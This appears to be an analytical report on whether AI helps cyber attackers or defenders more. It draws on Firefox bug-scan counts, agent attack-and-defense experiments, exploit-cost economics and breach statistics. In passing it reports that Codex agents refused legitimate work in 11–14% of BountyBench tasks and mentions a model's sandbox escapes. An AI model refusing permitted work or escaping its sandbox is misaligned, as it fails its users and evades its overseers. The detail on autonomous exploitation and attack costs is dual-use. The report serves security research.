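| April | Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| April | Other models in Mozilla's system | about 37 |
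| October | OpenAI tools, fixed in Firefox 159 | 167 |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 |

Anthropic reported the first scan, which took two weeks and found 14 high-severity flaws. Mozilla then built its own search system, first with Opus 4.6 and later with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws from the larger scan as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The October figure and the credit to OpenAI come from TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports the November figure, which is OpenAI's own. Some of those 81 flaws may also be among the 167.

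The scans found flaws much faster than people and older tools had. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Firefox hadn't become worse. One of the flaws was 15 years old and another was 20, and years of automated testing and expert review had missed both.

Mozilla's leaders expect the supply of bugs to run out. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes its technology chief, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. An attacker might therefore have found any one of them, but few people were probably about to find a flaw that had gone unreported for 20 years. In May, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's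 hidden bugs, and the autumn results support that.

Older evidence on depletion is mixed. Replying to Rescorla in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment found signs that flaws were running out in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With more data, Ozment and a colleague later concluded that depletion had started later and gone more slowly than the first analysis predicted. Pesoli and colleagues report that, twenty years on, Mythos Preview found long-lived bugs in OpenBSD too. Apparently, the flaws that people could find had been running out while others remained in the code.

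Anthropic's count of candidate flaws in other open-source projects was still rising in November, but it covers many projects, so it can't show whether any one project is running out of flaws.

### Cleaner code or a model at its limit?

Successive scans can find fewer and fewer flaws even when most of the flaws remain. If a product has 300 flaws, a model finds two thirds of the remaining ones in each scan, and the developers fix everything it finds, four scans will find 200, 67, 22 and 7 flaws, leaving about four. If the product instead has 1,000 flaws and the same model can recognize only 300 of them, the four scans will find the same numbers, but more than 700 flaws will be left.

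A defender can tell these cases apart by running a different model on the same code. If the second model finds hundreds of flaws after the first has stopped finding any, the first had reached its limit. The defender can also give the first model an old version of the product with flaws the developers already know about, as the *Will It Mythos?* test did. If the model finds most of the old flaws but almost none in the current version, the current version probably has fewer flaws, at least of those kinds. The age of each new finding also helps, because if the flaw was in code that an earlier scan examined, that scan missed it.

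The drop in Firefox's table from 271 to 167 and then 81 is therefore weak evidence that flaws are running out. The numbers come from different models, and in April Mozilla was scanning only selected files and functions, so later scans may have covered code that Mythos Preview had never examined. Developers also changed Firefox between scans. For the same reasons, the autumn findings don't prove that Mythos Preview had found all it could, but they do show that Firefox still had flaws after its scans.

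Changes to Mozilla's release schedule and bug reporting make the totals harder to compare. According to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), Firefox has released new versions more often since September. If releases came twice as often, 167 fixes in one release would be the same pace as 334 per release under the old schedule. Mozilla also used to group many internally discovered memory bugs under one CVE number, the official identifier for a published flaw, but now gives each bug its own advisory. Three grouped entries in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs, which could have produced 316 separate entries under the new policy.

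Rescorla warned of a similar mistake in the opposite direction. People lose interest in old software, so they report fewer flaws in it even if it is no safer. The number of flaws found by AI scans can fall for similar reasons, when the budget runs out or the team moves on to another product. To show that code is getting cleaner, a defender needs to report the effort behind each scan along with the number of flaws.

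Better models keep raising the limit on which flaws can be found. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November model is better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor. A company that scanned its code with the April model until nothing more turned up is well protected against attackers using that model, but less so against attackers using the next one. It can regain that protection by scanning again with the new model, provided that it gets the model before attackers do.

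### Shared blind spots

A defender who uses the same model as its attackers can find and fix the flaws they would find, but an attacker with a different model may find others. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws and two models can each find 800 of them, 700 of which are the same. A defender who uses only the first model, and fixes everything it finds, leaves nothing for an attacker with the same model, but an attacker with the second model still has 100 flaws to use. If the defender runs both models and fixes everything they find, the 100 remaining flaws are ones neither model can find.

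If most software makers rely on the first model, they will tend to miss the same kinds of flaws. An attacker who learns to find one kind could then use that skill against many products. No single maker would see this shared weakness in its own results, even if the model gave it good coverage.

Agreement between similar searchers can also make a product look safer than it is. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them appear in a second. The same method works for flaws if the two searches are independent. When two teams each find 100 flaws and have ten in common, the estimate is 100 × 100 ÷ 10, or 1,000. In the earlier example with easy and hard flaws, the teams had 38 in common, so the estimate would be only about 265. Two teams whose models found the same 100 flaws would conclude that they had found them all, even though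 900 remained.

Mozilla spreads this risk by combining several AI models with people and with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to make it crash. Models other than Mythos Preview accounted for about 37 of April's fixes, and methods like fuzzing accounted for about another 37. Mythos Preview might have found some of those bugs too, so these figures don't measure how many it would have missed. Still, the extra searches are a small burden for Mozilla compared with the harm a missed flaw could do to its users.

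Some defenses don't depend on finding the right flaw. After outside researchers had escaped Firefox's restricted process several times with the same kind of trick, Mozilla changed the browser's design to block that kind of escape instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the AI models' logs, they saw that the new design had stopped many attempts to escape this way.

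## Does AI make attack cheaper faster than defense?

Mozilla can search Firefox with several models partly because AI has made each search cheap, but attackers' searches have become cheaper too. In the Blotto and Lotto games, equal savings cancel out, so the balance depends on whose costs fall further.

Cheaper attacks also make more targets worth attacking. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that an exploit costs about the same to develop however many people use the software, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to develop and each break-in earns $500, so the attacker needs 100 victims to cover the cost. If AI cuts the development cost to $1,000, two victims are enough, and a program that only a few dozen companies use becomes profitable to attack. Those companies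 may have spent nothing on defending it, so cheaper defense saves them no money, and they now face a new expense.

### Where each side could gain more

As Chismon of the NCSC argued, attackers get clear feedback and lose little when they fail. An agent that attacks 1,000 companies at $1 each and succeeds 1% of the time breaks into ten of them for $1,000. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* adds that defenders have to deal with the failed attempts too. If every attempt sets off an alert that takes an analyst paid $60 an hour 15 minutes to investigate, the 1,000 companies together spend $15,000. AI could do much of that work, but only if the companies trust it to dismiss alerts.

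Defenders have better access to their systems than attackers do. A company has its own source code, passwords and network plans, and can legally test its systems as hard as it likes. An outside attacker may have only the finished program or an internet address. Some defenders also get strong models first, as Project Glasswing's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Cheap bug-finding may also help defenders more than it helps exploit sellers. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the price of a reliable exploit needn't fall to the cost of running a model, because many of the candidate flaws a model produces are useless for an attack. A defender can use a demonstration much rougher than a reliable exploit as evidence that a bug is worth fixing.

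### Agents attacking and defending the same machines

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compared AI attack and defense directly. They ran 23 matches on a hacking competition platform, each between two AI teams with identical machines that contained security flaws. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrative access to its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services went down.

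The last column gives the chance of seeing a gap at least this large between attack and defense if the true rates were equal:

| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share | p-value against attackers' 28.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
| Defender also kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
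| Defender also kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

Defense looked much easier than attack when defenders didn't have to keep their services running. With that requirement, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

This doesn't show that the two sides were equal. With only 46 teams, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders who kept their services running to a 22-point lead for attackers. Attackers also failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines (72%), but most of these don't count as complete defenses under the strictest test because the defender had fixed nothing or had lost some service. Many attackers ran out of time or never found a way in.

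The agents cost about $4 per team in each match, and people sometimes had to redirect them. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and wants defenders to adopt it. The platform has since closed, so nobody can repeat the matches.

In a follow-up, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave the agents advice from game theory. A language model turned an agent's logs into a map of possible attack paths. Software then solved a game on the map, in which the attacker picks a path and the defender randomly picks points to inspect. The agent received a short summary of the solution. In 44 test attacks on one well-known flaw, this advice raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9% and cut the cost per success from $0.32 to $0.12. The sample was small enough that a difference of this size could still be due to chance.

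The advice helped most when a team's attacking and defending agents shared one map. Such teams won 52.4% of matches and lost 28.6% against teams without advice. Against teams whose two agents had separate maps, they won 55% and lost 15%. Since both teams had identical machines, anything an agent learned about its own team's machines was also useful for attacking the opponent's. Outside a competition, the owner of a system can always attack it to defend it better, while an outsider may have no copy to practice on. That favors defenders, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

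### Finding, exploiting and patching for money

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, put prices on the work. They rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Eight AI agents then tried three kinds of task, with up to three attempts at each. In the detection task, the agent had to find a flaw without any hints and prove it with a working exploit. In the other two, it got a description of the flaw and had to exploit or patch it. The table shows four of the agents, with the cost in model fees for each success, calculated from the totals that Zhang and colleagues report:

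| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex with o3-high | 12.5% ($25) | 47.5% ($1.79) | 90% ($1.25) |
| OpenAI Codex with o4-mini | 5% ($35) | 32.5% ($1.15) | 90% ($0.58) |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 | 5% ($93) | 57.5% ($1.74) | 87.5% ($2.34) |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5% ($102) | 67.5% ($2.33) | 60% ($2.75) |

Claude Code and the custom agent used the same model. Claude Code, which has special tools for editing files, was much better at patching, while the custom agent was slightly better at exploiting. Whether an agent does better at attack or defense can therefore depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's Codex agents also refused legitimate work in 11–14% of cases.

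Finding the flaw was by far the hardest and most expensive part, and both sides have to do it. An attacker who passes the detection task already has a working exploit, while a defender still has to write the patch, which adds only a dollar or two. The models tested date from early 2025, and today's are much better at finding flaws. If detection gets cheaper for everyone, the later steps will matter more.

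Money is an imperfect measure here. The eight agents together completed patches worth $69,508 in rewards and detections worth $9,700, but these totals count each flaw once for every agent that solved it. The rewards are also what companies pay for help, which may be far less than a criminal could earn from the flaw. A patch counted as a success if it stopped one known exploit and passed the existing tests, so some patches may fail against a different exploit.

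### What a repaired flaw cost in DARPA's competition

The AI Cyber Challenge tested repair on a larger scale. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the competition, the US defense research agency DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025, and teams built systems to find and fix flaws in open-source C and Java projects without human help. In the final, the teams found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, but ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* gives 63. The smaller number fits the rates DARPA later published, 86% found and 68% patched. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%.

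DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, counting demonstrations and reports of flaws as successes along with patches. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and model fees, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That is too high an estimate for a company running one such system, because several teams could spend money on the same flaw. The company's cost per patched flaw probably lies between the two figures. Neither figure includes the work of building the systems or deploying patches.

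The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them, all in Java. The competition shows that repair became much more effective within a year, but it had no attackers, so it doesn't show whether repair improved faster than attack.

### Smart contracts

Recent AI agents have been better at attacking than defending smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks built from 541 real attacks on these programs. The best scores were 37.5% for detecting flaws, 43.7% for exploiting them and 23.4% for patching them. The top agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profits from 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case.

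Smart contracts suit attackers unusually well. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that thefts are often instant and irreversible, and that anyone can copy the blockchain's state into a private test environment. A thief can therefore practice unseen until an exploit works, and doesn't need money mules, a requirement that limits bank fraud. The profit in Huang and colleagues' test also excludes the cost of finding vulnerable contracts, because every contract in it had a known flaw.

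Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, include that search in their economic model. They first built an agent, A1, that writes an exploit, tests it on a copy of the blockchain and revises it until it makes a profit. Across 36 past attacks, the best model, o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of runs. The agent took $9.33 million in simulation, $8.59 million of it from a single contract.

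Their model is a race. An attacker and a defender scan every new contract with the same tool, at a cost c per scan. A share ρ of contracts have a flaw that would let a thief take an amount V, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. The attacker takes the whole amount. The defender reports the flaw and receives a reward, or bounty, equal to a share b of V. Their expected profits per scan are:

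attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c

Each side breaks even when its expected profit is zero:

attacker: V = 2c ÷ ρ

defender: V = 2c ÷ (bρ)

Gervais and Zhou assume that a scan costs $3, one in 1,000 contracts is flawed and the bounty is 10% of the flaw's value. The attacker then breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000, and the defender when it is worth $60,000. If the typical flaw is worth $30,000, the attacker makes an average of $12 per scan and the defender loses an average of $1.50.

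| Share of contracts with a flaw | Attacker breaks even at | Defender, 10% bounty | Defender, 50% bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $600 | $6,000 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 |

The bounty alone creates the tenfold gap. When flaws are rarer, both sides need more valuable targets, but the ratio between their break-even values stays the same. The range of values at which only the attacker makes money still widens, from $5,400 in the first row to $540,000 in the last. The attacker can also reinvest more, because a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 further scans, while a $10,000 bounty pays for about 3,300.

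Gervais and Zhou say that closing the gap would take bounties close to the full value of the exploit, or a tenfold drop in defenders' costs. At 30 cents a scan, a defender earning a 10% bounty would break even at $6,000, the same as the attacker.

However, the "defender" in this model is a bounty hunter. A contract's owner stands to lose all of V, and can scan before launch, when there is no race. If a scan always finds the flaw and a thief would otherwise exploit it, a $3 scan that removes a one in 1,000 chance of loss is worthwhile for the owner of any contract that holds more than $3,000. An attacker with no rivals also breaks even at $3,000. The attacker also doesn't gain by focusing, because it can't tell in advance which contract has the flaw. It has to spend about $3,000 to scan 1,000 contracts, the same as the 1,000 owners spend together.

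The gap comes from leaving defense to outsiders who earn a 10% commission, and owners could close most of it by paying for scans themselves. This is harder for contracts already in use, because their owners must be able to pause or replace them. The $3 figure is also doubtful, since o3-pro cost $3.59 per run on average. Using $3.59 raises the two thresholds to about $7,200 and $72,000, which are still ten times apart.

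Anthropic ran a test that closely resembles the attacker's side of this model. In simulation, GPT-5 found two new flaws in real contracts and produced exploits worth $3,694, for $3,476 in model fees. A reader's comment under Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025) quotes the study's average cost as $1.22 per contract, which implies that the agent scanned about 2,850 contracts. That is roughly one flaw per 1,400 contracts, not far from Gervais and Zhou's assumption. An attacker would have made a profit of $218, while a bounty hunter paid 10% of the exploits' value would have received $369 and lost more than $3,000 after fees.

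Defenders also need to start early. Gervais and Zhou measured how long 19 past flaws had existed before someone exploited them, and calculated that o3-pro would have had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real attack if it had started at once. A week's delay cut this to 21%. Their abstract reports a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range ignores cases in which the agent never finds an exploit. The calculation assumes that only defenders have the tool.

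### What a rare success costs

Attackers can also buy success by trying repeatedly. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes:

| Test | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Spreading through a network with a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

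A success rate of 1.7% could still be dangerous, because many criminals could afford $224. Irregular sells security evaluations, so it benefits if AI companies take such risks seriously, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The success rates are less certain. One success in 24 attempts would give a rate of 4.16%, and if that is all the data Irregular had, the true cost per success could be anywhere from about $200 to almost $40,000.

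Spending more on each attempt helps too. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau. AISI reports that an attempt at its limit of 50 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so attackers could afford to go well beyond that limit. These tests covered only attacks, so they can't show whether an extra dollar helps attackers more than defenders.

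### Costs that the tests leave out

Irregular accepts that its measure is less useful when failure is expensive. At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker fails about 58 times for each success. If every failure costs $100 in new servers and accounts, the average cost of a success rises from $224 to about $6,000. If each failure also has a 5% chance of making the defender notice and close the route, the attacker has a 26% chance of ever succeeding against that target.

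Most of these tests had no live defender to hinder the attacker in this way. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added one to their simulated networks, it sometimes stopped the attacker completely. A flaw found in a test may also be useless in practice. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the faulty code may not run in the version people have installed, or that an attacker's input may never reach it.

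The tests leave out even more of the defender's costs. Codex with o3-high needed $1.25 in model fees to write a working patch. Installing that patch on all 300 of the company's systems would cost about $3,000 if each installation took ten minutes of staff time at $60 an hour. Cutting model prices by 90% would reduce the cost of Irregular's attack from $965 to less than $100 but save the company about a dollar. As long as attackers mostly pay for computing and defenders mostly pay for labor, cheaper models will reduce attackers' costs by a larger percentage than defenders' costs, unless companies also let software install the patches.

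## What breach and loss data show

Tests with AI agents measure what each side can do, while breach records show what has happened to real organizations. If cheap AI labor has already tilted the contest, the records should show it. The four views lead to different expectations:

- If narrow focus favors attackers, organizations with more systems should suffer more breaches, and AI should push the total up.
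- If enough investment favors defenders, attacks through software flaws should rise and then fall, starting with the software that defenders search hardest.
- If neither side has a built-in advantage, attacks should follow profit, and new flaws should bring new attacks only where someone can make money from them.
- If repair speed decides the outcome, more break-ins should start with flaws that already have a patch.

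The arguments lead to some of the same expectations. For example, more break-ins through old, unpatched flaws would fit both the focus argument and the repair argument. Gaps in the records also make any test rough.

### What the records leave out

Breach records alone can't measure the offense-defense balance, because the balance compares attackers' success with their effort and the records leave out failed attacks. Suppose attackers break into 100 companies in 10,000 attempts one year, and into 150 companies in 30,000 attempts the next. The records would show that breaches rose by 50%, but not that the success rate fell from 1% to 0.5%.

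Many successes go unrecorded too. The Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) notes that reporting an attack can damage a firm's reputation and give other attackers ideas. The UK technology ministry's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) found that only 40% of businesses that noticed a breach or attack told anyone outside the business about the most disruptive one. Changes in disclosure law can also change the number of recorded incidents, even when the number of attacks stays the same. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on US and other public records, incidents grew from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. The study attributes part of the early growth to new laws that forced companies to disclose breaches.

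Each dataset also covers a different group of victims. DSIT surveys businesses of every size, whether or not anyone has attacked them. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses about 70,000 US insurance claims and bases its loss figures on those with a recorded payout or reserve. Cyentia's losses come from incidents serious enough to leave a public trace, and IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) covers 602 organizations that had a breach. Their figures for a typical cost have almost nothing in common:

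| Source | Period | Cost of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT, most disruptive incident | 12 months before a survey in August–December 2025 | £0 (median) |
| Verizon, insurance claims | January 2019–October 2025 | $83,000 (median) |
| Cyentia, public records | 2024 | almost $3 million (median) |
| IBM, breached organizations | March 2025–February 2026 | $4.99 million (average) |

Rare large losses dominate the totals. A tenth of the claims in Verizon's study cost more than $920,000, and one in 40 cost more than $5 million. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. Companies with at least $2 billion in revenue made only 2% of those claims but accounted for 51% of the costs, according to Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs*. A few incidents can therefore look like a trend. At the insurer Resilience,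 breaches at clients' suppliers caused 34% of losses in the first half of 2025 and 2.3% a year later, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

### Totals since 2023

The best-known totals moved in different directions between 2023 and 2025. In the table below, the latest breach counts come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), and the earlier ones from Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) and ASIS International. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* gives Google's count of exploited zero-days. PPC Land gives the losses Americans reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the number of complaints. Verizon's years run from November to October. The UK figures come from three successive surveys.

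| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in Verizon's data | 30,458 | 22,052 | over 31,000 |
| Breaches in Verizon's data | 10,626 | 12,195 | over 22,000 |
| UK businesses that noticed a breach or attack | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| UK businesses hit by ransomware | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Zero-days used in attacks | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Complaints to the FBI | – | 859,532 | 1,008,597 |
| Losses reported to the FBI | – | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |

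Verizon's breach count almost doubled in the latest year, but Verizon had also added contributors and collected more data in bulk from extortion and spying campaigns. The share of its incidents that were breaches rose from 35% to 55% and then to about 71% over two years. A change in what Verizon collects is a more plausible explanation for this rise than attackers suddenly becoming twice as successful.

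The UK survey shows no increase, and it is a better guide to trends because it doesn't depend on victims coming forward. However, it counts attempted attacks that businesses noticed, and about half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing (fake messages that try to trick staff). About 21% of all businesses had experienced any other kind of attack. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) attributes the earlier drop from 50% to 43% mainly to small firms noticing less phishing. Criminals may have sent fewer phishing messages, or written ones that were harder to recognise.

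Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 44%, but hit 1% of UK businesses, down from 3%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of breaches and the second is a share of businesses. Verizon's bulk collection also includes data on ransomware gangs, which may raise its ransomware figure.

In Verizon's data, 69% of victims didn't pay the ransom, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that 86% of victims among the insurer's customers refused to pay in 2025, while initial demands rose 47% to more than $1 million. To receive the same number of payments, a gang that collects from 14% of its victims has to break into more than twice as many companies as one that collects from 31%. Neither source reports the gangs' total income, so it could still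 have grown.

The FBI's loss total rose by 26%, but it mostly measures fraud, which accounted for more than $17.7 billion. Much of this fraud, such as a fake investment site that takes a person's savings, doesn't require anyone to break into a network. The brochure from the FBI's IC3 lists $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, compared with $435 million to data breaches and a separate $1.3 billion to breaches of personal data.

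### More AI-assisted crime, or more crime?

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or about 4% of all losses. Total losses grew by about $4.3 billion that year, so even if all the AI-linked losses were new, they would explain only about a fifth of the growth. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes the FBI's warning that its AI figures may be too low. A victim may not know that AI wrote the messages or faked the voice on the phone.

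AI's share is larger and growing quickly in IBM's sample. In a press release, IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches involved attackers who used AI, and that AI-driven attacks increased by 56%. If both figures measure the same thing, the previous year's share would have been about 16%. The average cost of a breach rose by 12%.

None of this shows that AI caused additional breaches. If criminals commit 100 break-ins a year and start using AI in 25 of them instead of 16, the AI share rises by 56% but the number of victims stays the same. IBM can't rule this out, because it studies only organizations that have had a breach.

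Verizon's data suggests that much of attackers' use of AI is substitution. The median attacker used or researched AI help with 15 known techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques rare in existing malware. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, this looks like more of the existing weapons, not yet a new kind of weapon.

### How intruders get in

Software flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common start to a breach in Verizon's data. The figures leave out breaches that began with an employee's mistake or misuse:

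| First step | Previous report | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Using stolen or guessed credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Pretexting | not tracked | 6% |

In pretexting, the attacker uses an invented story to talk the victim into helping, for example by calling a help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a password. Verizon used to count some of these cases under credentials. By that method, the latest figure for credentials would be 16%, which is still a fall.

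Passwords still matter more than the table suggests, because intruders also use them after getting in. Credentials played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches, and in 43–60% of the incidents in Cyentia's public records over the past decade. AI agents seem to use them too. When models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin.

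Few of the exploited flaws are zero-days. Joos (2026) reports that attackers had used about 23% of newly exploited flaws on or before the day they became public. If the same proportion held for the Verizon breaches that began with an exploited flaw, about 7% of all Verizon's breaches would have started with a zero-day. This estimate is crude because attackers can use one zero-day to breach hundreds of companies, and they also use many flaws that have been public for years. Verizon found that 80% of the flaws attackers use almost every day dated from before 2024.

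These figures support the view that slow repair is a bigger problem than secret flaws. They also suggest that defenders would gain only a limited amount from finding every flaw in their software. In Verizon's data, doing so would remove the first step in fewer than a third of breaches, and attackers could switch to other first steps, as Schneier expects.

In Resilience's insurance claims, by contrast, known flaws caused 25% of client losses in the second half of 2024 but only 7% in the first half of 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They were still the largest technical cause, since most losses now involve tricking people. Resilience's clients are large, with average revenue of $2.04 billion according to its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), so they may patch faster than the organizations in Verizon's data. A few expensive claims could also explain the drop.

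### Do larger organizations suffer more breaches?

Comparing large and small companies offers a rough test of the coverage argument. A large company has more systems than a small one, but also a larger security budget. In the weakest-link game, the outcome depends on the budget per system, so the argument predicts more breaches at large companies only if their budgets grow more slowly than their number of systems.

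Large companies do have far more incidents. Cyentia compares the number of incidents in each revenue group with the number of firms. The multiples make sense as a group's share of incidents divided by its share of firms, so 1 is the average rate:

| Annual revenue | Relative incident rate, 2009 | Relative incident rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| $10–100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 |
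| $100 million–1 billion | 17 | 7.2 |
| $1–10 billion | 110 | 32 |
| $10–100 billion | 530 | 77 |
| Over $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 |

In 2024, the largest firms had incidents about 1,200 times as often as the smallest. But each had at least 10,000 times the revenue, so the largest firms had far fewer incidents per dollar of revenue.

In other samples too, incidents rise with size, but more slowly than size does. Coalition's customers with more than $100 million in revenue made claims at a rate of 5.72% in 2025, compared with 1.21% for those with less than $25 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. In the latest UK survey, 42% of micro, 46% of small, 65% of medium and 69% of large businesses noticed a breach or attack. The shares that were victims of cyber crime, a narrower category, were 17%, 24%,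 41% and 48%.

In a given year, 48% of large UK businesses (at least 250 employees) are victims of cyber crime, compared with 17% of micro businesses (fewer than ten). If a large business had the same risk as 25 independent micro businesses combined, its chance of at least one cyber crime a year would be 99%. Large businesses probably also notice more of the attacks against them, so the true gap between the two groups may be smaller.

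Large companies also attract more attackers, so their extra incidents may not come from having more systems. The Office of Financial Research used scores from CyberCube, a security ratings company, and found that exposure to attack rose with revenue in every sector. Security scores were fairly high for very small firms, dipped for those with revenue of $1–10 million and rose sharply for the largest. The Office suggests that very small firms score well mostly because they have little worth stealing. Firms in the $1–10 million range have enough to attract criminals but often lack the resources for a strong defense. But the scores come from a model, so they partly reflect its assumptions about who gets attacked.

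These datasets fit the coverage argument and the argument that attackers target richer companies equally well. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare companies that are equally attractive to attackers but have different numbers of systems, and the datasets record revenue, not the number of systems.

The trend over time is harder to explain with the coverage argument. Cyentia estimates that a typical firm's chance of an incident within a year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. It more than doubled for firms with less than $100 million in revenue, but fell by a third (50% in Cyentia's list of key findings) for those with over $100 billion, even though the largest firms presumably added many systems in those years. Cyentia offers several guesses, including bigger security budgets at large firms and a shift by criminals toward large numbers of easy victims. Cheaper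 attacks would produce that shift by making small firms worth attacking.

Losses can rise even when incidents fall. At the insurer Chubb, claims from large US customers fell from about 15 to about 10 per 100 policies, while the average claim nearly doubled to $4.4 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). The cost of claims per policy therefore rose by roughly a fifth to a third.

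A single way in seldom costs a large company everything, contrary to what a strict weakest-link objective would imply. In Verizon's claims study, the median loss was $38,000 for companies with less than $25 million in revenue and $283,000 for those with more than $250 million. For the larger companies, that is at most about 0.1% of annual revenue. Even among the worst 2.5% of cases, larger companies lost about 2% of revenue or less, compared with over 7% at small ones. Insurance claims leave out stolen secrets and much of the damage to a company's reputation, so this evidence is stronger for ordinary crime than for spying.

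### Record patching without a matching rise in attacks

The Next Web reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in July 2026 and that Oracle fixed 1,449, up from 309 in July 2025. Martin reported in late September that nobody had yet seen the summer surge in attacks that should have occurred if more known flaws meant more attacks.

Counts of exploited flaws support this. VulnCheck (2026) found 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to discovery by AI tools, or 1.3%, so these flaws were about as likely to be exploited as any others. The US government's catalog of exploited flaws showed no increase either, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026).

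One explanation is delay, because half of exploited flaws have their first confirmed attack more than 80 days after publication. A count in June therefore misses many attacks on flaws published in the spring. VulnCheck's November review found that attackers had still exploited almost none of the flaws credited to Anthropic, which is some evidence against this explanation. But many of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished then, and attackers may have been slower to get models as capable as Mythos Preview.

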